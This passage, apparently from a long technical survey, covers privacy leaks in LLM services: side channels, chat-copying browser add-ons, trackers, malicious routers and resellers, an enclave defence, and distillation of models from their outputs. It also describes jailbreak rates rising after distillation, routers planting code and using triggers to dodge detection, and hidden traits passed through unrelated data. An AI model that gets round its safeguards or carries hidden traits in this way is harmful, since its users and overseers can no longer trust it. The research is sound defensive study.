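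Several providers already batch tokens, probably to cut network traffic and screen updates, with widely varying results. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Plus sent about four tokens per message, and the Whisper Leak attack still scored 99.1% against it. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55, and the attack scored 83.5%. When McDonald and Bar Or simulated batches of five tokens, traffic from most of the models they tried became much harder to classify, but the score for GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and they could not explain why.

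Injecting packets cut the attack's score from message sizes by 18 points for Grok 3 mini but not at all for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues found that adding one dummy packet for every five real ones lowered topic accuracy by only about 2 points on average, while adding one for every real packet lowered it to between 12% and 39%.

Carlini and Nasr suggest hiding the pace of token generation by sending one token at fixed intervals, with an empty message whenever none is ready. At 100 messages a second, users would notice essentially no delay, but bandwidth would rise by 50–300%. At one message every 80 milliseconds, bandwidth would rise by less than 10%, and each token would arrive 4–13 milliseconds later. This looks acceptable for a chatbot, since people read more slowly than the tokens would arrive.

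Delays have to be long to be effective, however. *Mirage* (2026) studies a related leak, in which one customer times a server's first token to learn whether the server has recently processed the same text for someone else. Its defence works by holding back nearly all first tokens until a time by which 97% of uncached requests would have produced one. Schemes that only imitated the normal spread of delays left timing differences that an attacker could use.

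A provider's padding may not protect people who use another company's chatbot. Many companies build their own chatbot on a provider's API. Their server decrypts the padded or grouped messages, then sends the text to the browser one token at a time. The GPT-4o chatbot in Zhang and colleagues' test worked this way, and the attack identified the topic of medical questions with 92% accuracy from the chatbot's traffic, compared with 73% from the traffic of OpenAI's API.

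### Agents and the 2026 evidence

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted chats with ten fairly small open models on their own server. The chats used 60 prompts in six categories, such as mathematics, code and summarisation. From the encrypted responses alone, a classifier identified the category of prompts it had not seen in training 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

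They didn't test padding or batching directly, but when they retrained the classifier without message sizes, its accuracy was still 59%, and without timing it was still 60%. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes the same limitation in theory: padding changes the size of messages but not their direction or timing.

Agents expose another pattern, because each call they make to the model produces its own burst of traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. Without any message sizes, an eavesdropper could still identify the task from the timing of the traffic 54–59% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. With sizes included, traffic from just one agent in the team was enough to identify the task 67–78% of the time.

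These agents all ran the same small model on one machine, and the classifier only had to choose among ten known tasks. On a busy office network, the observer would first have to separate one agent's traffic from everyone else's. *Detecting Shadow AI* considers these methods as a way for companies to find unapproved agents. It notes that the methods need a separately trained model for each agent and provider, and can't tell which user or program on a computer produced the traffic.

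## Who can read responses in plain text, and how do stored chats escape?

Routers and browsers both handle decrypted text, so an attacker who controls a router or has software in the user's browser can copy the text without having to guess anything from packet sizes. The copy includes any reasoning or summary that the provider sends, but not reasoning that stays on the provider's servers.

### Browser add-ons

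In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser add-on, was copying its users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and five other chatbots. The add-on had six million users on Chrome alone. Many of them had presumably installed it for privacy, since a VPN hides a user's traffic from the local network by sending it through another company's servers.

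When a user opened one of the eight chatbot sites, the add-on placed a script in the page that took over the browser's functions for sending and receiving data. The script picked out the prompts and answers, and the add-on sent copies to its publisher's servers. The copying happened whether or not the VPN was on, and users had no setting to stop it. The add-on also offered an "AI protection" feature that warned people before they shared personal data with a chatbot, but switching it off did not stop the copying.

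The publisher added this code in an update on July 9, 2025. Browsers update add-ons automatically, so people who had installed a harmless version received the new one. Koi found the same code in three more of the publisher's add-ons, including an ad blocker. All four were available for Chrome and Microsoft Edge, and the user counts on the eight store pages add up to 8.03 million. That total double-counts anyone who installed two of the add-ons, and some of these users may never have opened a chatbot.

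Koi found the copying in the add-on's code. The evidence that anyone sold the conversations comes mainly from the publisher's privacy policy. According to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025), the publisher belongs to BiScience, which Koi describes as a data broker. In the policy, the publisher said it collected prompts and outputs, shared raw browsing data with BiScience and passed on prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". It also promised to filter out personal identifiers but didn't guarantee that this would always work.

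Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls the extension's collection of AI chats a grey area because the publisher technically disclosed it. That seems generous to the publisher. The updated setup screen mentioned "ChatAI communication", but users who installed the extension before July never saw it. The publisher also declared on the Chrome store page that it didn't sell user data to third parties outside approved uses.

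Seven of the eight store pages carried a "Featured" badge, which Google says it awards only after its staff review an add-on. Microsoft told The Hacker News that it was investigating, while Google did not immediately reply. Goodin reported in *Browser extensions with 8 million users collect extended AI conversations* (2025) that all eight versions were still in the stores late on December 16. The four add-ons had disappeared from the Chrome store by December 18 and from the Edge store by December 23. Koi couldn't tell whether Google had removed the Chrome versions or the publisher had withdrawn them, but Google had taken away their badges the day before.

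A second case came to light within weeks. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome add-ons, with about 600,000 and 300,000 users, that imitated a legitimate AI sidebar by the company AITOPIA. The add-ons asked permission to collect anonymous usage data. If the user agreed, they read ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations off the page and sent them to a remote server every 30 minutes, along with the address of every open tab. Uninstalling one add-on opened the store page of the other.

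OX Security reported both extensions to Google on December 29, 2025, and Google replied the next day that it was reviewing them. When OX Security published its findings, both were still available and the larger one still had its "Featured" badge. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* later confirmed that they were no longer in the store.

A smaller case followed in July 2026. 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) reports that Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, a Chrome add-on that promised to improve prompts, took conversations from nine AI services. The add-on had about 100,000 users.

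### Trackers that the chat service installs

Some chat services give outside companies access by loading their code, as most commercial websites do, for advertising, usage statistics or recordings of what visitors do on the page. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited the websites of 42 chatbots, including specialised ones for health, law and education. They recorded the network traffic and modified the browser to trace each transfer to the user action that triggered it.

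Twenty-one of the 42 services sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent the user's prompts word for word. Even a short title, such as "Stopping sertraline while pregnant", can reveal sensitive health information to an advertiser. Many services also sent the user's email address, which lets the tracking company link the conversation to a name. These figures give a small legal chatbot the same weight as ChatGPT, so they don't show what share of all chatbot conversations leak.

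Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, found similar transfers in the websites and phone apps of nine prominent services. Several providers sent titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with an identifier that stays with the user over time. The researchers expect advertising to bring more tracking into chatbots, and cite a Reuters report that OpenAI ran an advertising pilot with the ad company Criteo in early 2026.

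Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) covers a proposed class action over trackers on Perplexity's home page. The plaintiffs allege that the trackers gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations with the company's AI search engine.

### How many routers misuse what they read

A router's operator can read the traffic without leaving any trace that a customer could find. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, therefore planted cloud-service credentials and a cryptocurrency key as bait and watched what happened to them. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities.

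| What the router did | Routers | Share of 428 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accessed planted cloud credentials | 17 | 4.0% |
| Inserted malicious code into replies | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) | 2.1% |
| Used triggers to evade detection | 2 | 0.5% |
| Took money with a planted cryptocurrency key | 1 | 0.2% |

The 4% is a minimum for snooping, because the test would have missed an operator who copied every conversation into a database but never tried the credentials. But more than nine in ten of these routers were free services from public lists, so the percentages are weak evidence about large commercial routers or ones that companies run for themselves.

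Short tests can also miss a dishonest operator. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes some tampering that began only after 50 requests and some that targeted sessions where the agent ran commands without asking the user.

Even an honest operator may pass the text to someone else. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key and set up weakly secured decoys to see who would use them. The key was used to generate 100 million tokens. The decoys handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They conclude that seemingly harmless routers can end up sending their customers' traffic through such a service. The customers would be unlikely to notice because a client configures only the first hop, as Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out.

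Attackers can also break into the router's software. In March 2026, they published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router. Fu and colleagues report that these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Help Net Security, the malicious code had access to every request and response on affected systems.

### Resellers and model swaps

Some intermediaries sell access to models that their customers can't easily buy directly because of price, payment methods or the country they live in. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs, which they define as unofficial resellers that use their own credentials, get around regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests.

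The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Only one service had a valid company registration, and four had shut down by the time the study appeared. A customer who learns that such a service kept or sold their conversations may have nobody to sue.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the services in depth. They compared the style of the replies with that of known models, a method called fingerprinting, and 11 of 24 model offerings failed the check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own API for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84%, while all three resellers' versions scored about 37%. Fingerprinting can't prove which model answered. A swap would matter for privacy as well as quality, though, because it could send the customer's text to a company the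 customer never chose.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) covers newer models and a more respectable part of the market. The researchers tested 20 relays, another name for these intermediaries, that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose relays that had English websites and accepted credit cards or PayPal. They asked each model 25 hard questions five times, both through the relay and through the official API, and flagged relays whose accuracy differed significantly from the API's.

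Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link between low prices and odd answers is plausible but unproven. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official API got them all right. A cheaper model, altered settings or added instructions could each cause this. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven gained or lost a flag.

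Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Sixty thousand tokens is about 45,000 words. The relays may have added hidden instructions to the requests or counted tokens differently, and at least one charged its customer for the extra tokens.

Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 replies, but their tests could have missed such attacks. Although Liu and colleagues caught nine routers, they found only one of their 28 paid routers inserting code. At that rate, a sample of 20 would contain no such router about half the time. Wu and colleagues also used simple, one-off requests without credentials, which may not trigger an attack aimed at coding agents.

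As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, these tests can't show whether a relay stores conversations, which it could then sell as training data.

### Sealing a router with an enclave

Most proposed defences address tampering. Liu and colleagues suggest that providers sign their responses so that clients can detect changes, but Crosley reports that they found no major provider doing this. Fu and colleagues found that restricting an agent to approved commands, or having another model review each response, helped only partly. None of these measures stops the operator from reading the responses.

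*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the customer's text away from the router's operator altogether. Its system, AEGIS, runs only the code that handles this text in an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner can't look inside. The router's billing, account and management software runs outside the enclave.

The customer still needs to know that the enclave contains the right code. AEGIS establishes this through a process called attestation:

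1. The operator publishes the source code of the relay. The customer reviews it, builds the program from it and records the program's fingerprint, a short string that would change if anyone altered the code.
2. At the start of a session, the enclave's hardware platform signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the program that is actually running and ties it to that connection.
3. A small program on the customer's computer checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If they differ, it sends nothing.
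4. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The enclave decrypts the request and sends it over a second encrypted connection to a provider on a fixed list.
5. The reply returns the same way. The operator receives the number of tokens, the status and the delay, which is enough to send a bill.

Xie and colleagues note that existing enclave-based routers let customers check the code only after they have sent their text, so a failed check comes too late to protect it.

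The delay is small. In tests with no real model behind it, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request. The same relay code outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for 2 milliseconds. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Requests to real providers took around a second, so a user wouldn't notice these delays. The delay grows with the length of the request, reaching 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. This affects coding agents more than chatbots because the agents resend long histories.

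All four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues describe worked against an ordinary router but failed against AEGIS. Xie and colleagues recorded the traffic passing through the operator's machine and found only encrypted data.

Customers still have to trust Amazon's hardware and signature, because the prototype runs on Amazon's cloud. They also have to trust whoever reviewed the relay's code. Xie and colleagues kept that code to 851 lines so that a customer, or a coding agent working for one, could realistically check it. When they planted ten faults as a test, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. That is encouraging, although a malicious programmer would try harder to hide a fault than researchers running a pilot.

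The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted messages. It is better placed to exploit them than an eavesdropper on café Wi-Fi, because all the customers' traffic passes through its machine and it can use its own provider accounts to generate as many practice examples as it likes. AEGIS repackages the provider's messages, which undoes any padding the provider added. Xie and colleagues suggest adding padding inside the enclave but haven't built it.

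These protections help only if the operator adopts them. A reseller that swaps models or sells logs has a strong incentive not to adopt them, but a company choosing a router could require attestation.

### Stored copies

An enclave protects a conversation in transit, but the provider still receives it in plain text and may keep it. Many services give each saved conversation its own web address. Oliveira and colleagues found that some providers didn't check who was requesting the page, so anyone with the address could read the entire conversation.

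Such an address is long and hard to guess, but other companies may already have it. Oliveira and colleagues warn that trackers could use these links to read whole conversations, including anything the user wrote before the tracker loaded. The two AITOPIA imitations collected the address of every open tab, so their operators could have obtained such links for services whose chats the add-ons didn't copy directly. Search engines can index any public page they find, and in 2025 shared chats began appearing in search results, including some that people had meant to show to only one colleague.

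Courts can also order a provider to hand over stored chats, even when there has been no security failure. Malwarebytes notes that OpenAI had to hand over chat data in December 2025. Encryption and access checks don't prevent this, because the provider itself retrieves the records. Storage settings and zero-retention contracts are therefore more useful than they might appear, because they affect whether the provider still has the records.

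### What users and firms can control

Add-ons are the easiest of these readers to remove. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) advises companies to let staff install only add-ons from an approved list. The list needs regular review because Urban VPN Proxy would have passed an inspection in June 2025 but failed one in July. At home, the simplest precaution is to use chatbots in a separate browser profile with no add-ons.

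Mishcon de Reya also recommends business accounts with contractual data protection. The contract limits what the provider may do with a conversation, but it doesn't bind add-on developers, whose software can read chats on a business account as easily as those on a free one.

Developers can avoid router operators by connecting directly to the provider. If they need a router, they can use the features by which Zhang and colleagues recognise legitimate services as a reasonable checklist: a registered company, a published route to the provider, a privacy policy and the option to use their own key. A firm can also run the router itself, but it must then keep the software up to date. Crosley counts eleven security advisories for LiteLLM, including one for a flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send out the firm's provider keys.

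Users can delete old conversations and shared links, and firms can ask for zero retention where the provider offers it. Firms can also limit which files a coding agent may open, which keeps passwords out of the conversation. Malwarebytes suggests resetting passwords and clearing cookies after a leak. That stops a thief from using stolen logins, but the thief still has the text of the conversations.

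## How does training on another model's outputs transfer its abilities?

Anyone with enough saved conversations from a model can use them for distillation. The technique began as a way for companies to shrink their own models, and much of it is still done in-house. The mathematics is the same whoever owns the teacher model, but an outsider gets a weaker training signal.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

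Suppose the text so far reads "The test fails because the password has", and that only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| expired | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| changed | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| leaked | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A developer who can read both columns adjusts the student's weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the student predicts the teacher:

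loss = −Σ p(k) ln q(k)

Here p(k) is the teacher's probability for token k, q(k) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. In the example, the loss is −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 0.89. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would have a loss of about 0.80 rather than zero, because the teacher splits its probability among three tokens.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained why the whole column is worth more than the right answer. An image classifier may give a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. Those ratios show the student how the teacher generalises. Since the numbers are often too small to affect the loss, Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution with a temperature, T:

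p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(k) is the teacher's raw score for token k. At T = 1 this gives the ordinary probabilities. At T = 2 the teacher's column above becomes roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the unlikely tokens count for more. The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to T = 1 afterwards.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training images. Once its bias against answering "3" was corrected, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

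### Learning from text alone

A customer with black-box access sees the token the teacher picked, but not the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher writes "expired", the student's loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. This is lower than 0.89 because the loss now depends only on the probability the student gave to that one token, not because the student is any closer to the teacher.

Training changes the student's raw score for each token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. The targets are the teacher's probabilities if those are fully available, but if only the teacher's text is available, the target is 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for the others.

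| What the student sees | How often | Loss | Push on "expired" | Push on "changed" | Push on "leaked" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three probabilities | – | 0.89 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "expired" | 70% | 0.69 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| "changed" | 20% | 1.20 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| "leaked" | 10% | 1.61 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

Every single sample pushes too hard, and three in ten push "expired" the wrong way. But the last three rows, weighted by how often they occur, add up exactly to the first. The loss averages out in the same way. One sample typically differs from the true value by about 0.31, the average of 100 samples by 0.03, and the average of 10,000 by 0.003.

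A distiller seldom gets 100 samples at the same point in a text, because two long answers soon diverge. Instead, the averaging happens across similar points in different answers, since the same weights handle them all. Sampling also recovers the teacher's common choices much better than its rare ones. A token with a one-in-a-million chance will be missing from almost any collection of samples, so most of the faint signals from which Hinton's student learned about the digit 3 are lost.

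Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, extended distillation to whole sentences in machine translation. The exact loss sums over every sentence the teacher could write, which is too many to compute. Even a vocabulary of three tokens allows 59,049 sequences of ten tokens. Kim and Rush instead trained the student on one translation of each sentence that the teacher rated highly. From German to English, that translation carried only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Their best student still ran ten times as fast as its teacher with little loss of quality.

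Kim and Rush noted that one could also sample sentences from the teacher, which is how developers usually distil language models today. Developers collect the teacher's answers, with its reasoning if they can get it, and train the student to predict each token in this text.

### Other jobs for a teacher

A teacher model can help choose the training questions as well as answer them. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini write the reasoning traces for a small training set. They had Anthropic's Claude grade two Qwen models' attempts at the questions, dropped any question that either model solved, and had Claude sort the rest by subject.

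Models can write the questions too. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) started with ten factual questions and answers and had ChatGPT produce 6,000 more. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 sources of maths questions by training a student model on each. A model-written set produced the highest average score, 58.8, followed by a human-written set at 58.5.

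Grading becomes more valuable when the grade serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but it can't judge whether an essay is helpful. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, to train its R1 model, had another of its models compare pairs of answers and used 66,000 such pairs to train a reward model that scores helpfulness. A company could instead buy such judgments from a competitor, and none of the teacher's answers would then appear in the student's training text.

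The teacher can also correct the student's own attempts. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which the student writes a solution and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. The penalty for a token is ln q − ln p. If the student in the example writes "leaked", the penalty is ln 0.2 − ln 0.1, or 0.69. If it writes "expired", the penalty is −0.34, which amounts to a reward. Because this method grades every token, it shows where the solution went wrong, whereas reinforcement learning gives one grade for the whole solution.

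This needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. A customer who gets only text from the teacher would have to use written comments or a verdict instead.

### From imitation chatbots to reasoning models

In 2023, many developers believed that they could copy ChatGPT cheaply. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. At first the copies seemed to succeed, because paid raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

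The copies did worse on tests of factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model scored 20 before training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards, close to the 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same question. The copies also sounded authoritative in 98% of their answers, which may explain why the raters missed the mistakes.

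The one clear success was training on the 6,000 synthetic factual questions, which raised the same LLaMA model's score from 20 to 27 and closed more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one narrow skill was practical but copying all of a model's abilities was not.

Two years later, much smaller datasets produced much larger gains. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 Gemini traces. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. Making it continue reasoning whenever it would have stopped raised this to 17, compared with 18 for Gemini.

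Choosing the questions carefully seemed to matter. A student trained on 1,000 random traces from the same pool solved 11 problems, while one trained on all 59,000 solved 16. But the test had only 30 problems, too few to tell whether the other 58,000 traces helped.

DeepSeek trained six open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, using no reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a model of the same size and family, without a teacher, and that model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps.

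Guha and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments to find a good recipe, then used it to build a public set of 1.2 million examples.

| Student | Teacher outputs used | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 800,000 | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, from OpenThoughts | 1.2 million | 69.0% |

The number at the end of each name is the student's size in billions of weights. OpenThinker3 also did much better than DeepSeek's student of the same size on newer problems, scoring 53% against 38% on AIME 2025. Its reported 20-point lead on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, is less certain. Guha and colleagues measured 33.2% for DeepSeek's student, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to under 5 points.

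Training only on a teacher's text eventually takes much more data for each further gain. Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on 400,000 prompts, and it scored 60% on AIME 2024. The company estimated that another 10 points would take about 2 million prompts. The same gain took about 77,000 more prompts, and 9 to 30 times less computing, when a teacher model graded the student's own attempts. The Qwen team had earlier reported 74.4% from this method after 1,800 hours of chip time, compared with 67.6% from reinforcement learning after 17,920 hours.

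By 2026, this method had become a standard step in building leading open models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers trained a separate expert for each subject and then distilled the experts into one model. Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Such teachers are usually no bigger than the student but have trained for longer on one subject. A company can use this method with its own models because it can see all their output probabilities. An outsider that has copied text from a competitor could still use the method afterwards with its own teachers.

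### Why the results improved after 2023

More data can't be the main reason. Even if each of the 1,000 s1 traces had been 10,000 tokens long, the set would have totaled 10 million tokens, less than a tenth of what Gudibande and colleagues used.

However, the kind of training data had changed. Guha and colleagues point out that Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 made long reasoning traces visible. The tasks were also narrower. The 2025 projects trained and tested models on the same subjects (maths, code and science), which is roughly the setting where imitation had already worked in 2023.

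The student models were also more capable before they were trained on the traces. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their Qwen model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in its original training, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated an existing ability. Only 53.6% of the s1 traces reached the right answer, which supports this. Guha and colleagues likewise tried many ways of filtering out wrong answers and found no significant benefit. So many errors should harm a student that learned mainly facts or solutions from its teacher, but might not harm one that learned to check its work and try another approach.

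In that sense the 2025 students were still copying style, but it was a style that helps to solve problems.

None of these studies trained a 2023 model on 2025 traces, which would have separated the two explanations. DeepSeek's results do suggest that size alone wasn't the obstacle. Its student built on a newer Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 50.4% on AIME 2024, although it was smaller than the 13-billion-weight model that gave disappointing results in 2023.

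### What the student has to bring

Training on a strong model's outputs doesn't always produce a good student model. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) found that training on reasoning traces often made small students worse. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests.

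The student has to be able to follow the trace. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with nearly identical accuracy, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. The student scored 58.96 with the ordinary teacher and 56.88 with the brief one, presumably because the brief one skipped steps that a weaker model needs. Provider summaries also skip steps, though a copier may be able to reconstruct enough of the missing ones.

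The training questions also limit what transfers. OpenThinker3 beat DeepSeek's student by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields, OpenThinker3 scored 10.2% and DeepSeek's student scored 12.4%. A company that wants a general copy of a frontier model therefore needs outputs from every area it cares about.

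### Practice and the reasoning boundary

A teacher model's outputs cover only the situations the teacher encounters. Suppose a student model learns debugging from records of a strong agent repairing login code, and the agent always opens the right file by its second step. If the student opens the wrong file when working alone, none of its training examples show how to recover. Thinking Machines calls this compounding error, and it gets worse as tasks get longer. Training the student on its own attempts fixes this.

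Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what distillation and reinforcement learning each contribute. They trained models from several families on the same maths questions, using one method or the other, and measured pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of 96%. With a large k, pass@k shows what they call the reasoning boundary, the problems a model can solve at all given enough tries.

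Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy more than distillation in almost every case, while distillation expanded the reasoning boundary more. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy. The proposed explanation is that the two methods treat unlikely answers differently. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes a student for giving a very low probability to something the teacher might write. If the student in the three-token example gave "changed" a probability of 0.01, that token's contribution to the loss would rise from 0.24 to 0.92. The student therefore spreads its probability over more answers, which brings new solutions within reach along with new mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes answers that already work more likely, but it can't reward a solution that the student never produces.

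This seems to contradict DeepSeek, whose distilled 32-billion-weight model easily beat the one trained by reinforcement learning. The teachers probably account for much of the difference, because DeepSeek's student learned from R1, which is far larger than the 14-billion-weight Qwen model that taught most of Javaheri's students. The two studies agree on combining the methods, since DeepSeek also expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled students substantially. Javaheri and colleagues could test the combination only on students with up to 3 billion weights, so any claim about its value for a frontier-sized model is an extrapolation.

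When a teacher grades a student's own attempts, the training appears to work more like reinforcement learning. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the benefit shrank as the number of attempts grew. When only the trained student had solved an AIME problem in 256 tries, the researchers gave the original student 768 more. They did not observe that training expanded the set of problems the student could solve. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), a study of small models, at most an eighth of the improvement came from problems the student had never solved before.

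An outsider who sees only a model's text can still use the form of distillation that lets a student occasionally solve problems it couldn't solve before. Solving them reliably takes further training, which the outsider has to pay for. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* argues that a test run right after distillation therefore understates what the copier has gained.

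### Do refusals and other safeguards carry over?

Training on another model's outputs sometimes transfers its safety behavior too. Gudibande and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT conversations that included refusals. The models then produced less toxic text than before and learned to decline requests in a similar way to ChatGPT.

A company that collects only maths or code outputs will get few examples of refusals, and training on them may weaken its student's existing tendency to refuse. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling on harmless tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that the success rate of one type of attack against Llama 3.1 70B rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after the model was trained on R1's reasoning.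 Some other models in the same study changed much less, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

Deliberately copying refusals can also backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Only 3.1% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) worked on o1-mini, but students trained on its safe refusals became easier to jailbreak. One possible reason is that the students saw only the refusals and not the reasoning behind them, so they learned how to word a refusal but not how to judge when one is needed.

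Some of this damage comes from further training itself, whether or not there is a teacher. Earlier research showed that further training on harmless text written by people can also weaken refusals. A developer can add safety training afterwards, but someone who copied a model to escape its restrictions has no reason to.

Other safeguards run in software outside the model. When DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreak prompts, 85.9% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 4.3% when the company's filtering software was on. A student trained on R1's answers doesn't come with that software, so whoever runs the student has to build their own.

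### Traits passed through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that don't appear in its training text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, and it sometimes added cat jokes. The researchers called this subliminal learning. It worries developers because a filter checking the numbers would find nothing to remove.

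*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. Its experiments used open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation for the GPT results remains uncertain.

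If the study is right, large distillation projects should be less exposed to the effect, since they have good reason to train all the weights. Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell behind full training on large datasets. Cloud and colleagues also saw no effect when teacher and student came from different base models. That is normally the case when a company trains its own model on a competitor's answers, but not when it distils its own experts into a sibling model.

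## Can hidden reasoning be recovered through ordinary access?

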